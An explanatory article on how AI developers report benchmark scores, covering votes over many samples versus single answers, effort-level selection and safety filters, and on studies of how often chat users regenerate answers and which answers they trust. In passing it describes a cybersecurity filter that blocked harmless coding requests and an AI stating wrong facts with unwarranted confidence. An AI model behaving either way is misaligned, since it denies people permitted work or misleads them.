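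OpenAI employees objected on X that the chart left out o3-mini's own 64-sample score. The choice changed the ranking, since o3-mini had the higher single-answer rate, at 86.5% against 77.3% for Grok 3.

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that the company had used the same method as OpenAI. He was right that OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3-mini had also stacked a 64-sample vote, shown as shading, on top of the single-answer rate. But those charts compared OpenAI's models with one another and showed the vote for each of them, while xAI's chart showed it for Grok 3 but not for its main rival. TechCrunch reported that someone outside both companies had redrawn the chart with 64-sample votes for nearly every model. It also cited the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who pointed out that nobody knew what each model's best score had cost to produce.

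Other developers were already separating the two kinds of score. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek said it estimated the single-answer rate of its R1 model by averaging between 4 and 64 samples per question, and it labeled the scores that came from votes over 64 samples. Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet a week after Grok 3. On the science test GPQA Diamond, Anthropic reported 78.2% for single answers and 84.8% when a scoring model helped choose among 256 samples. It said the released model did not offer this kind of parallel sampling.

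In March 2025, Google's table for Gemini 2.5 Pro had separate rows for "single attempt" and "multiple attempts". It listed Grok 3's scores on the 2025 AIME as 77.3% for a single attempt and 93.3% for multiple attempts, so readers could now see both figures without interpreting the shading on a bar. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 86.7% on a single attempt. For a later version of the model, Google said that its single-attempt scores used no voting or parallel sampling, and that it averaged several trials on small benchmarks.

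### What Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. By default, each capability score is the average of five trials, with the model reasoning at maximum effort under the default sampling settings. Some tests use more or fewer trials. OpenAI gave less detail when it announced GPT-6 Astra the same month, September 2026. Newer versions of these models came out in November.

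| Published score | Answers per question | Vote or other selection | Single-answer figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Fable 5.1, SWE-bench Pro (software repair), 81.2% | 5, averaged | None | The score itself |
| Anthropic: Fable 5.1, Humanity's Last Exam with tools, 65.0% | 5, averaged | None | The score itself |
| Anthropic: Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work), 55.8% | 15, averaged | None | The score itself |
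| Anthropic: Mythos 5.1, ArXivMath (research math), 91.3% | 4, averaged | None | The score itself |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, SRE-Bench (analyzing compiled software), 88.0% | One attempt | Best effort level | The score itself, with 99.2% for four attempts |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, Terminal-Bench 4.0, 57.9% | Not given | Best effort level | Unclear |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard math), 97.6% | Not given | Best effort level | Unclear |

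Anthropic's scores in this table are all avg@n scores, which estimate how often one answer succeeds. ArXivMath has 49 problems, so four runs produce 196 answers. Mythos 5.1 got 179 right without tools and 184 right with them, so its published scores of 91.33% and 93.88% differ by five answers.

More trials don't remove every source of uncertainty. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research tasks, Anthropic found that on about two-thirds of the tasks, a given model succeeded either at least 80% or at most 20% of the time. The models thus resembled the hypothetical Model A, which is always right on some questions and always wrong on others. Most of the uncertainty in the score therefore came from which tasks were in the test, and running the same 70 tasks again would do little to reduce it.

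OpenAI published SRE-Bench scores for both one attempt and four, which together are more informative than either would be alone. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every task had been equally hard for Sol, it would have solved about 96% of them within four attempts, but it failed nearly a third of them all four times. Astra's failures were usually on tasks it could solve on another try.

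A few of the scores in these documents measure how often a single attempt meets every requirement of a task, though their labels sound like the every-time rate. Fable 5.1 has a "strict" pass rate of 41.7% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and an "all-pass" rate of 19.1% on the Legal Agent Benchmark. Neither rate measures how often the model would succeed five times in a row. On the legal benchmark, the model met an average of 90.8% of the individual criteria, so most of its failures came from missing only some of them.

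Repeated grading can cause a similar confusion. For DRACO, a test of research reports, Anthropic had another Claude model grade each report five times and took the mean. Averaging reduces noise from the grader, but five grades of one report don't show whether the model would write an equally good report next time.

### Choosing the best effort level

OpenAI's note under its GPT-6 Astra tables reads, "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." OpenAI tested the model at several levels of reasoning effort and published the highest score for each benchmark. It therefore chose the effort level after seeing the scores, but it used a single level for all of a benchmark's questions rather than picking the best of several answers to each one.

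Some of that winner's lead can be luck. Suppose a model's true score is 70% at each of five effort levels, and each measured score varies by chance with a standard deviation of two points. The highest of the five measured scores will average about 72.3%. This bias shrinks if the developer averages many runs at each level, or if one level is clearly better than the rest. A reader who doesn't know the number of runs cannot tell how large the bias is.

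*跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), a critical commentary from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, reports that OpenAI published a score of 78.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, the model's successor, on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long office and computer tasks. That score came from the second-highest effort level. The model scored 77.6% at the highest level, so the choice of level made little difference here. The commentary also reports that OpenAI's comparison with Claude Fable 5.2 left out nine tasks on which a backup model had replaced Fable.

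Anthropic reports scores at maximum effort by default, which avoids selecting the best result afterward, but many users won't choose that setting. On CursorBench, a set of coding tasks that the software company Cursor runs in its own product, Fable 5.1 scored 73.4% at maximum effort and 68.0% at medium.

More effort can also lower a score. On FrontierCode, another coding test, Fable 5.1 scored highest at medium effort, and Anthropic published that result, 63.6%, instead of the one at maximum effort. At higher levels the model solved more of the problems but sometimes made small unrequested changes, such as adding a comment to a neighboring file. The test counts any change outside the task as a failure. Anthropic found that an instruction to be brief reduced these changes, but it reported scores without the instruction.

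OpenAI did the opposite on the same benchmark. It gave GPT-6 Astra a message asking for clean code and no unrelated cleanup, similar to part of the message the model gets in Codex, now the name of OpenAI's coding product. Astra scored 64.5%, 0.9 points above Fable 5.1. Both choices are defensible, because OpenAI's is closer to what a Codex user gets and Anthropic's is closer to what a developer gets by sending the bare task to the model. But the test conditions differed, so the gap is weak evidence about which model writes better code.

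### Is the tested model the one that users get?

A properly measured single-answer rate can still be for a different product from the one most people can use. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter filters for cybersecurity and biology. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. The general public can use only Fable, so 55.8% is the relevant score for most people. OpenAI also used that score in its comparison with Astra's 57.9%. Fable's score has a standard error of up to two points and Astra's has no stated margin, so Astra's lead of about two points could easily be due to chance.

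The product behind a model name can also change within a few weeks. In June 2026, Mercor, a company that tests models on professional work, published *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead*, which reports a single-answer score of 65.5% on Mercor's software benchmark, APEX-SWE. When Anthropic re-released the model with a new cybersecurity filter, the score fell to 54.8%, as Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports. The filter flagged more harmless coding requests and sent blocked ones to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The drop of almost 11 points is well beyond the 6.2-point margin Mercor gave for the June score.

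Testers have to decide how to score questions that a filter blocks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam but scored 53%, because Opus 4.8 answered in its place. Counting every refusal as a failure would have lowered the score by up to nine points. The 53% figure is right for someone whose product switches to Opus automatically, and the lower one is right for a developer who has not turned on the backup, but neither measures Fable's ability alone.

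Anthropic tested its model under conditions close to those of the public product on OfficeQA, a test that uses old US Treasury documents. It ran Fable 5.1 through its public programming interface, with the normal filters, backup models and output limit, and the model scored 80.2%. However, the result depends heavily on how the model receives the documents, which Anthropic supplied as extracted text. When Databricks, which created the benchmark, had the earlier Fable 5 read page images instead, the model scored 57.9% on the harder portion of the test. Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without the filters, scored 67.1% on that portion when Anthropic ran it with extracted text. Users who upload scanned documents may get results closer to the one Databricks found.

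OpenAI ran its GPT-6 Astra tests in its research environment or through its API, and warned that ChatGPT's answers could differ slightly because of its system prompts and tools. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists the November models as available in ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API. 极客公园 reported that they were still missing from the ordinary ChatGPT chat window as of November 18. People who used only that window were getting first answers from a different model, so GPT-6.2's scores did not apply to the answers they saw.

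### Products that run several attempts

Some products run several attempts in the background and return one answer, so a many-sample score sometimes describes what the user receives. To estimate how often the returned answer is right, testers should run the whole process many times, count each complete run as one sample, and average the results.

Three companies sold products of this kind in 2025, and published scores for them next to their standard models:

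| Product | Price at launch | Test | Standard model | With parallel attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok 4 Heavy | $300 a month | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 38.6% | 44.4% |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | $250 a month | Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 21.6% | 34.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 pro | $200 a month | GPQA Diamond, no tools | 85.7% | 88.4% |

These models are now out of date, but the comparison shows how to report scores for such a product. The relevant score for Grok 4 Heavy subscribers was 44.4%, while for people on xAI's $30 plan, who got the standard Grok 4, it was 38.6%. Parallel attempts may not explain all of the gains. Google, for example, had also trained Deep Think to make better use of its longer reasoning.

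Even a product that uses parallel attempts can differ from the system whose result the developer announced. In July 2025, Google announced that an advanced version of Deep Think had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. When Google released a faster version to subscribers in August, it said that this version had reached only bronze level in its own tests.

In November 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI also published separate results for a "Heavy" mode of its Kimi K2 Thinking model. The mode ran eight attempts in parallel and had the model combine them into one answer. This raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam from 44.9% to 51.0%. Unlike a majority vote, combining attempts this way also works for essays and reports.

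Teams of AI agents also use several copies of a model, but the copies usually divide a task instead of each attempting all of it. Anthropic tested five copies of Fable 5.1 that exchanged messages and shared code while rebuilding existing programs. It estimated that the team reached an average score of 0.6 in half the working time of a single agent, at a higher cost. Anthropic published this result separately from the single-agent score of 87.6%, so readers can tell which one applies to them.

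Cost is the main obstacle to offering the very large votes of 2024 and 2025 as products. Claude Fable 5.2, at maximum effort, leads the general ranking in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* with a score of 65. It takes about 44 minutes per task, at a cost of $26.54. Eight attempts at one task would cost about $210, and a vote over 64 would cost about $1,700. Running the attempts in parallel would limit the extra wait but not reduce the bill.

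OpenAI still sells a higher tier, GPT-6 Astra Pro. In September 2026, it made the standard GPT-6 Astra available to Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers, and Astra Pro to all of these except Plus subscribers. The announcement does not explain how Astra Pro works, and the name alone is not evidence that it runs parallel attempts as GPT-5 pro did. The tables of scores cover only the standard Astra, so they do not show how much the Pro version adds.

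## How often do users ask for another answer?

In the public data, users did not try the same request again after most chatbot answers. Regeneration means asking for a new answer to an unchanged prompt, usually by pressing a button under the first answer. No major chatbot provider appears to have published how often people do this, so it is harder to say whether most users never regenerate.

How often users ask for another answer affects which benchmark score is relevant. The single-answer success rate applies to users who stop after one answer, whereas users who keep regenerating until they like an answer are selecting one from several.

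OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on how people use their chatbots, but they choose what to include. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel told Eileen Guo for the MIT Technology Review article *We still don't know how people are really using AI*. Outside researchers mostly depend on conversations that users agree to share. Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, which pools 24,521 such conversations from seven earlier datasets.

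### Repeated requests in WildChat

The closest public figure comes from WildChat, a large collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, describe how they built it by offering free access to people who agreed to the publication of their chats. The first full release has about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o sort the user messages in this release into five types:

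| Type of message | Share of all messages | Share of follow-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Opening message | 27.07% | |
| New request | 40.40% | 55.4% |
| Another try, with feedback | 26.51% | 36.3% |
| Same request, nothing new | 4.77% | 6.5% |
| Praise | 1.25% | 1.7% |

The last column leaves out opening messages, which come before any answer. About one in 15 follow-ups repeated a request without adding anything. Users were more than five times as likely to try again with feedback, such as a correction or a clearer description of what they wanted.

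These figures seem to cover only conversations with at least two user messages. WildChat conversations average about 2.5 user messages, so opening messages would make up about 39% of user messages, rather than 27%, if the figures covered every conversation. If the shares among follow-ups are right, about 4% of answers across all of WildChat led to a plain repeat and about 22% led to another try with feedback.

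A repeated message is only a proxy for pressing a button to regenerate an answer. Zhao and colleagues describe an interface with a text field and a "Run" button, and mention no such button. Sending the same text again takes more effort than one click, so people might ask for another answer more often in a product that has the button. But some repeats may have followed an error or a reply that broke off halfway, and those repeats are weak evidence about the quality of complete answers.

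Retyping a request and regenerating an answer also give the model different prompts. When a user retypes a request, the conversation already contains the first answer, which the model can reword or correct. Regeneration normally leaves out the old answer and draws a new sample from the original prompt, so the new answer is as likely to be correct as the first. An answer to a retyped request could be more or less likely to be correct.

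The 4.77% also leaves out some second tries. Jin and colleagues counted a request as new if the user substantially reworded it. The same request repeated in a fresh conversation would have counted as another opening message.

### How far can the labels be trusted?

Labels made by hand show people commenting on answers much more often than the GPT-4o labels do. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 34 WildChat conversations and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages and 135 of the 145 later ones, or 92% of follow-ups. In the GPT-4o labels, repeats, tries with feedback and praise add up to only 45%.

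Part of the gap comes from definitions. Liu and colleagues counted a question about something missing from the answer as feedback, while GPT-4o may have treated many such questions as new requests. The 34 conversations were also unusually long, with about six user messages each. Long conversations contain more feedback. In Jin and colleagues' data, tries with feedback made up 83% of user messages after the fifth turn.

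Labeling errors may account for some of the rest. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, to decide whether each follow-up contained feedback, and compared its labels with their own. It was right 41.6% of the time and found only 36% of the feedback. Labeling every message as feedback would have been right more than 80% of the time. GPT-4o is a stronger model and worked from different instructions, so these results don't estimate its error rate. Repeated messages are also easier to notice than implied criticism, so the figure for plain repeats is probably more reliable than the figure for tries with feedback.

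### Asking for more without complaining

Some people ask for another answer because they want several. *Prototypical Human-AI Collaboration Behaviors from LLM-Assisted Writing in the Wild* (Mysore, Das and colleagues, 2025) studied 250,000 writing sessions from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and 68,000 from WildChat, all with at least two user messages. The common types of follow-up, including requests for more output, each appeared in roughly 18% to 30% of sessions.

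Requests for another answer were especially common when people wanted a catchy product name, title or email subject line. In one example, a seller of handmade shoes asked for an eye-catching subject line and then for ten more. The seller may have liked the first suggestion. Variation between samples is useful for this kind of work, and frequent requests for more are not evidence of bad answers.

Design tools have a similar pattern. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026) reports that 44.4% of chat users of a commercial creative assistant reformulated a request. Most of them wanted to revise a design they were looking at, for example with a bluer color or a bolder font. A regenerate button would not have helped them much, because it would not have let them specify what to change.

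### Conversations that end after one answer

Without a regenerate button, a user can ask for another answer in the same conversation only by sending another message. The share of conversations in which users ask for another answer is therefore at most the share with a second user message.

Two recent papers add to the WildChat figures. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, analyzed a later and much larger WildChat release, along with data from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and compare the answers. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, collected the ChatGPT histories of 300 people, who had obtained them using their rights under European data protection law. The histories contain 825,672 prompt-answer pairs.

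| Data | Period | Average user messages per conversation | Conversations with a second message |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, first full release | April 2023 to May 2024 | 2.5 | 41% |
| WildChat, larger release | April 2023 to July 2025 | 1.7 | 17.6% |
| compar:IA | October 2024 to May 2026 | No figure | 22% |
| Donated ChatGPT histories | December 2022 to January 2026 | 6.0 | No figure |

In the first three rows, most conversations ended after one answer. Most of the second messages were probably not retries, since more than half of the follow-ups in Jin and colleagues' data were new requests. People who wrote again often sent more messages after that. In the larger WildChat release, users sent another message after 17.6% of first answers but after 73.5% of later ones.

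The drop from 41% to 17.6% between the two WildChat releases may partly reflect a change in who used the service. Judging by IP addresses, the first release has about five conversations per user, while the larger one has fewer than two. People who try a free website once have little reason to have a long conversation.

The donated histories look quite different, but they come from committed users, since Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. The average of six messages also does not show how many of their conversations stopped after one answer. It would still be six if 90 conversations had one message each and ten had 51.

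Researchers could in principle use exported ChatGPT histories to measure how often users regenerate answers, because a regenerated answer leaves two replies attached to the same prompt. Karnam and colleagues studied conversation topics, the disclosure of personal data and how ChatGPT steers its users, but did not report how many prompts had more than one reply. Someone with access to the same files might be able to count them.

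Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* doesn't measure how many people leave after one answer, because its sample consisted of 9,830 conversations from January 2026 that already "included several back-and-forths". The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI Fluency Index finds that polished AI output makes users less likely to check for errors* reports that 85.7% of the conversations Anthropic studied showed signs of iteration and refinement, but that percentage applies only to this sample and can't be taken as the share of all users who keep working on an answer.

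### Who is in the public logs?

Most of these figures come from WildChat, whose users were not typical. Zhao and colleagues hosted the service on Hugging Face, a website popular with AI developers, and people shared links to it on Reddit. The researchers expected many users to have a technical background. They also warned that a service without accounts may attract people who want to discuss things they would avoid on a site where they could be identified.

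The mix of requests matters more for this question. In a sample of English conversations, 61.9% of opening requests were for creative writing or other writing help, 6.3% were for factual information and 6.1% were for mathematical reasoning. The 4% estimate for plain repeats therefore mostly describes people working on texts, and it could be quite wrong for benchmark-style questions with one right answer.

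The models are also out of date. About three-quarters of the conversations in the first release used versions of GPT-3.5, and the rest used early versions of GPT-4. Current models make fewer mistakes, which should give people fewer reasons to try again. But people also use them for longer and harder tasks, and may be more willing to ask for a second attempt at those.

Another problem with public logs is that WildChat's users knew others might read their messages. Karnam and colleagues point out that people may behave differently when they know researchers are recording them. Donated histories largely avoid this because people wrote the messages before deciding to donate them, but people with embarrassing conversations may decline to take part.

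Collections of shared chats have the opposite weakness. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots made public through share links. Users chose to share these conversations after having them, and probably picked ones they found interesting or useful. The conversations averaged 4.6 turns, nearly three times the average in the larger WildChat release.

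Conversation length also varies by product. In the shared chats, ChatGPT conversations averaged 5.3 turns, while those on Perplexity, which answers questions with citations from the web, averaged 1.4. This fits the idea that people who look up a fact usually ask once, but it is weak evidence because users of the two products may also differ in which chats they share.

Visitors to compar:IA are an unusual group too, since they come to compare models and many are in schools and universities. They see two answers from the start, so they have less need to ask for another. It is hard to say whether these biases together make the public figures too high or too low.

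### Chai's retry rate

One company has published research on the regenerate button itself. Chai runs an app in which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, defined its retry rate as follows:

retry rate = answers that the user regenerated at least once / all answers

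The retry rate is the share of answers that users regenerate at least once, so regenerating an answer five times counts the same as regenerating it once. This can differ greatly from the share of users who regenerate answers. If every user receives 20 answers and regenerates one of them, the retry rate is 5%, even though every user has regenerated an answer.

The paper gives no absolute retry rate, but Chai released 50 million partial conversations, each ending in a chatbot reply and marked to show whether the user had asked to regenerate that reply. Anyone with the dataset could calculate a rate for Chai's users at the time.

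The paper does report how the rate changed in a live experiment. Chai assigned new users to different versions of its chatbot and followed them for 30 days. One version showed the first answer the model generated. The other three used best-of-n selection with four answers, each with a scoring model that had learned to predict something different from past conversations. The table gives the change relative to the version without selection:

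| What the scoring model predicted | Retry rate | Average conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | −8.7% | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not retry | −7.9% | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | −8.2% | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. Choosing among four answers removed only about one retry in 12, so a retry rate of 10% would have fallen to about 9.2%. Surprisingly, the scoring model trained to avoid retries did not reduce them more than the others did.

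It seemed to keep more people on the app, though it barely lengthened their conversations. The retention figures each have a margin of about 4.5 points, so the gap between 12.1% and 24.7% is suggestive but not conclusive. If the gap is real, retries indicate some user dissatisfaction that conversation length doesn't.

How often people regenerate replies in companion chat is probably a poor guide to how often they do so for factual questions. A reader can tell at once that a character's reply is dull or out of character, and can easily press the button for another. Someone who asks a factual question often doesn't know the answer, so they have no reason to regenerate a wrong reply that reads well, like those in Jo's car-wash experiment. Companion users may also regenerate a good reply to see where else the story could go. Chai's chatbot was also a small model, with 6 billion parameters, that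 the company had trained further on novels. It was far weaker than anything a major provider offers now.

### Few answers, but perhaps many users

Many users can have asked for another answer at some point even if few answers lead to such a request. If every answer had a 4% chance of leading to a plain repeat, as the WildChat estimate suggests, a person would have a 50% chance of having repeated a request after 17 answers and a 98% chance after 100.

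The people who donated their histories to Karnam and colleagues had received about 2,750 answers each on average. Even if the chance of asking again after each answer were 100 times lower, at 0.04%, a person with that many answers would have a two-thirds chance of having done so at least once. This calculation assumes that everyone has the same habits, but some people probably retry constantly and others never do, which would lower the share of users who have ever retried. Still, it would be surprising if most heavy users had never asked for another answer.

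The claim is much more plausible for casual users. Karnam and colleagues found that nearly 95% of users in the larger WildChat release had only one conversation, and most conversations had only one message. Most of these users cannot have repeated a request there, though they may have on another service.

The share of answers that users retry is a better guide to which benchmark score to look at than the share of users who ever retry. Most answers are first attempts at a request, even if most regular users sometimes ask for another, so the single-answer success rate is the right starting point for ordinary chat. It is less suitable for brainstorming, where people ask for more answers on purpose, and for companion apps, where the retry rate could be much higher than 4%.

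### Why people stop

A missing retry doesn't necessarily mean that the user approved of the answer. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, analyzed 100,000 WildChat interactions and found that in 79% of the cases where the AI failed, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Counting only complaints and retries would have missed those failures.

Potts and Sudhof also replaced the old answers with answers from three recent models. Failures became much less common, but the vast majority of the remaining ones were still invisible by the researchers' definition. The original users never saw the new answers, so this part of the study relies on a judgment about how they would have reacted.

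*A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) includes the "Confidence Trap" among the patterns that Potts and Sudhof identified. In this pattern, the AI gives incorrect information with unwarranted certainty and the user accepts it. To an observer, the conversation looks exactly like a successful one. Someone who walks to the car wash on a chatbot's advice will notice the mistake on arrival, but someone given a wrong date or legal rule may not notice for months.

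A polished result can have a similar effect. Anthropic found that users checked Claude's work less when it produced a finished item such as a document or software. The Decoder notes that users may have assumed the work was finished because it looked finished. They may also have tested it elsewhere, in which case the chat log would not include the test or its result.

Explicit praise is too rare to fill the gap. It made up 1.25% of the messages in Jin and colleagues' data, and Mysore and colleagues found that praise, complaints and courtesies each appeared in only 1% to 5% of writing sessions. Praise can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues noticed that users tended to praise a model for going along with inappropriate requests it might have refused.

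Some people stop because they are tired of waiting. Slow answers are often answers to hard questions, so comparing fast and slow conversations would confuse the effect of waiting with the effect of difficulty. Chen, Zhu and Zheng avoided this problem by using days when a model's provider was congested, and answers of similar length took longer for reasons unrelated to the question. On compar:IA, doubling the wait for the first answers lowered the chance of a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23%. Most of the drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations. In Chai's tests, an artificial delay of one second shortened conversations by 3%.

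Other people stop because they have what they need. In the creative assistant, the company recorded users who left the chat and later exported their design as having abandoned the chat. That error inflated the chat's abandonment rate of 59.5%.

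## Do people who see several answers choose the better one?

A user who asks again and gets a different answer has to decide which one to believe. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly and the user collects two independent answers. Both are right 25% of the time, both are wrong 25% of the time, and exactly one is right 50% of the time. The chance that at least one is right, called pass@2, is therefore 75%.

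A user who picks between the two answers at random, or always takes the newer one, ends up with a correct answer 50% of the time, the same as with one answer. A user who can pick the right answer 70% of the time when only one is right ends up with a correct answer 25% plus 0.7 × 50%, or 60%, of the time.

For any success probability p, let s be the chance that the user picks the right answer when only one of the two is right. Then:

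chance of ending with a correct answer = p² + 2p(1 − p)s

| User's chance of picking the right answer (s) | Model right 50% of the time | Model right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 86% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 70% | 60% | 94% |
| 100% | 75% | 99% |

A second answer helps most on questions the model gets right about half the time, because the two answers are most likely to differ there. It does harm if people choose the right answer less than 50% of the time when only one is right, which could happen if the wrong answer is longer or sounds more confident.

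### The same answer, shown in two ways

A natural experiment on compar:IA, the French site for comparing chatbots, shows how much a choice can depend on something other than the text. Chen, Zhu and Zheng analyzed votes from March to May 2026, when the site was reusing old answers to save money. If a model had recently answered the same opening prompt, the site chose at random whether the visitor watched the model write a new answer or got a stored one from the same model.

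The site's developers had intended stored answers to appear gradually, like new ones, but the software cut the pauses short. The median stored answer took 0.3 seconds to appear in full, while the median new answer to the same set of prompts took 4.3 seconds. Visitors got a stored or new answer at random, so differences between visitors or questions should not explain a difference in votes.

Showing a stored answer lowered its chance of winning a decisive (non-tied) vote by 25.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 17 to 34). In direct contests between a stored answer and a new one, the stored answer won 22% of decisive votes. These figures exclude the many visitors who never voted. If a tie counts as half a win, the 25.8-point drop shrinks to 15.9 points.

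Many stored texts had won or lost votes when they were new, so the researchers could also compare each text with itself. Across 265 of these texts, the average text won 57% of its decisive votes when it streamed onto the screen and 29% when it appeared all at once. The draw did not cover every appearance of these texts, so the comparison is not fully randomized. For the 44 texts whose appearances were all covered, the drop was also about 28 points, but with a wide margin of error.

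Voters could give reasons for their votes, and most of the reasons were about content. When the same text appeared at once, voters were 23 points less likely to call it complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect. Since the wording was identical, some voters must have been responding to the delivery, whether or not they knew it.

The study did not measure correctness, so this doesn't show that people chose wrong answers. Many of the repeated prompts were simple, such as asking for the capital of France, and both models may have been right. In those cases, delivery could have decided between nearly equal answers. But the estimated penalty was also large, at 48 points, for answers of more than 1,500 characters, which give a careful reader more to compare.

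Someone who regenerates an answer in an ordinary chatbot usually watches both versions stream, so this penalty would rarely apply. Among streamed answers on compar:IA, taking longer to finish had no detectable effect on the vote, but an answer about 2.7 times as long as its rival won roughly 14 points more often. Longer answers may be better, but the votes don't show whether people chose them for that reason or because they seemed more thorough. A preference for one answer is therefore weak evidence that it is correct.

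### What people do when answers disagree

Even a user who can't tell which answer is right may learn something from seeing two that conflict. *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 252 people and one question: which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science? Participants gave their own answer, then read one, two or three passages based on ChatGPT output. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. Participants were not allowed to look anything up.

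People who read conflicting passages rated the AI as less capable. After adjusting for how many passages were correct, the researchers found that these readers also did better on questions about the content. This benefit appeared with two passages but not with three. With three, many people went with the majority, and the researchers suspect that a third passage was also too much to read closely.

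Disagreement among the passages made people less likely to change their answer, whether it was right or wrong. Of the people who started with the right answer, 8 of 9 switched to the wrong one after reading three wrong passages, compared with 11 of 16 when one of the three passages was right. Of those who started with a wrong answer, 11 of 12 corrected it after reading three right passages, compared with 27 of 38 when one of the three was wrong. These groups are small, and a single trivia question may not represent other tasks.

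*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) found the same trade-off in a larger experiment. People predicted from short profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend and whether a speed dater would want to meet a partner again. They then saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers and could change their predictions. Each adviser combined a prediction from a simple statistical model, which was right 70% of the time, with an explanation written by GPT-4o.

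People made better decisions with three advisers than with one on two of the three tasks. Their accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task and from 64% to 68% on the dating task. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. On the dating task, people with three advisers still did slightly worse than they would have by always following a single adviser.

The effect of disagreement is clearest in the cases where a person's first answer conflicted with most of the three advisers:

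| Task | Advisers | Kept a right answer when the majority was wrong | Switched to a right answer when the majority was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | All three agreed | 21% | 90% |
| Income | One dissented | 60% | 46% |
| Reoffending | All three agreed | 42% | 54% |
| Reoffending | One dissented | 75% | 31% |
| Dating | All three agreed | 32% | 59% |
| Dating | One dissented | 65% | 37% |

One dissenting adviser made people much more likely to stand by their own answer, which helped or hurt them depending on whether that answer was right. In these conflicts, final accuracy was no higher with a dissenter than without one, and on the income task it was lower, at 51% compared with 57%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to dissent, because a unanimous panel is also more likely to be right. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) reports a similar result for contradictions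 inside a single explanation, which lowered people's confidence without reliably changing their accuracy.

Agreement between outputs, by contrast, can falsely reassure people. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on used-car prices, the AI was right 75% of the time whether its outputs agreed or disagreed. Participants still found agreement reassuring. They got no feedback on their results, so they couldn't learn that agreement didn't make the AI more likely to be right.

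Agreement among samples can mislead. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 people either one or ten GPT-4 answers to the same question. One question was a puzzle about three girls, in which Keira is the oldest child in her family and Clarissa, who has a brother, is the youngest in hers. Asked who has an elder brother, eight of the ten answers printed in the paper began by naming Keira, who cannot have one, and two began with Clarissa, the right answer. Showing ten answers had no significant effect on people's trust in the model, but the study was too small to rule one out. In interviews about a different question, some participants said that the similarity of the answers made the model seem reliable.

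Asking a different chatbot may be more useful than asking the same one again, since two models are less likely to share every mistake. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. People who consulted another AI tended to be more accurate, while those who searched the web did not. Participants chose whether and how to check, and some never did, so the better results may partly reflect differences between the participants.

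### When software chooses

Software can compare far more answers than a person can, but it also makes mistakes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied programs that generate code until one version passes a set of tests. They took code that had passed the original tests of two benchmarks, including HumanEval, and ran it against much more thorough tests. Some of it failed, so the original tests had missed errors.

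Some wrong programs pass the tests however many attempts a model makes, so the share of passing programs that are correct limits the system's accuracy. Weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often. For some of these models, unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, a leading model at the time.

A formula from Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, makes the limit exact. Suppose that a checker accepts every correct answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones, and that the system submits one accepted answer at random. With n samples:

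chance of submitting a correct answer = (p / a) × (1 − (1 − a)^n), where a = p + f(1 − p)

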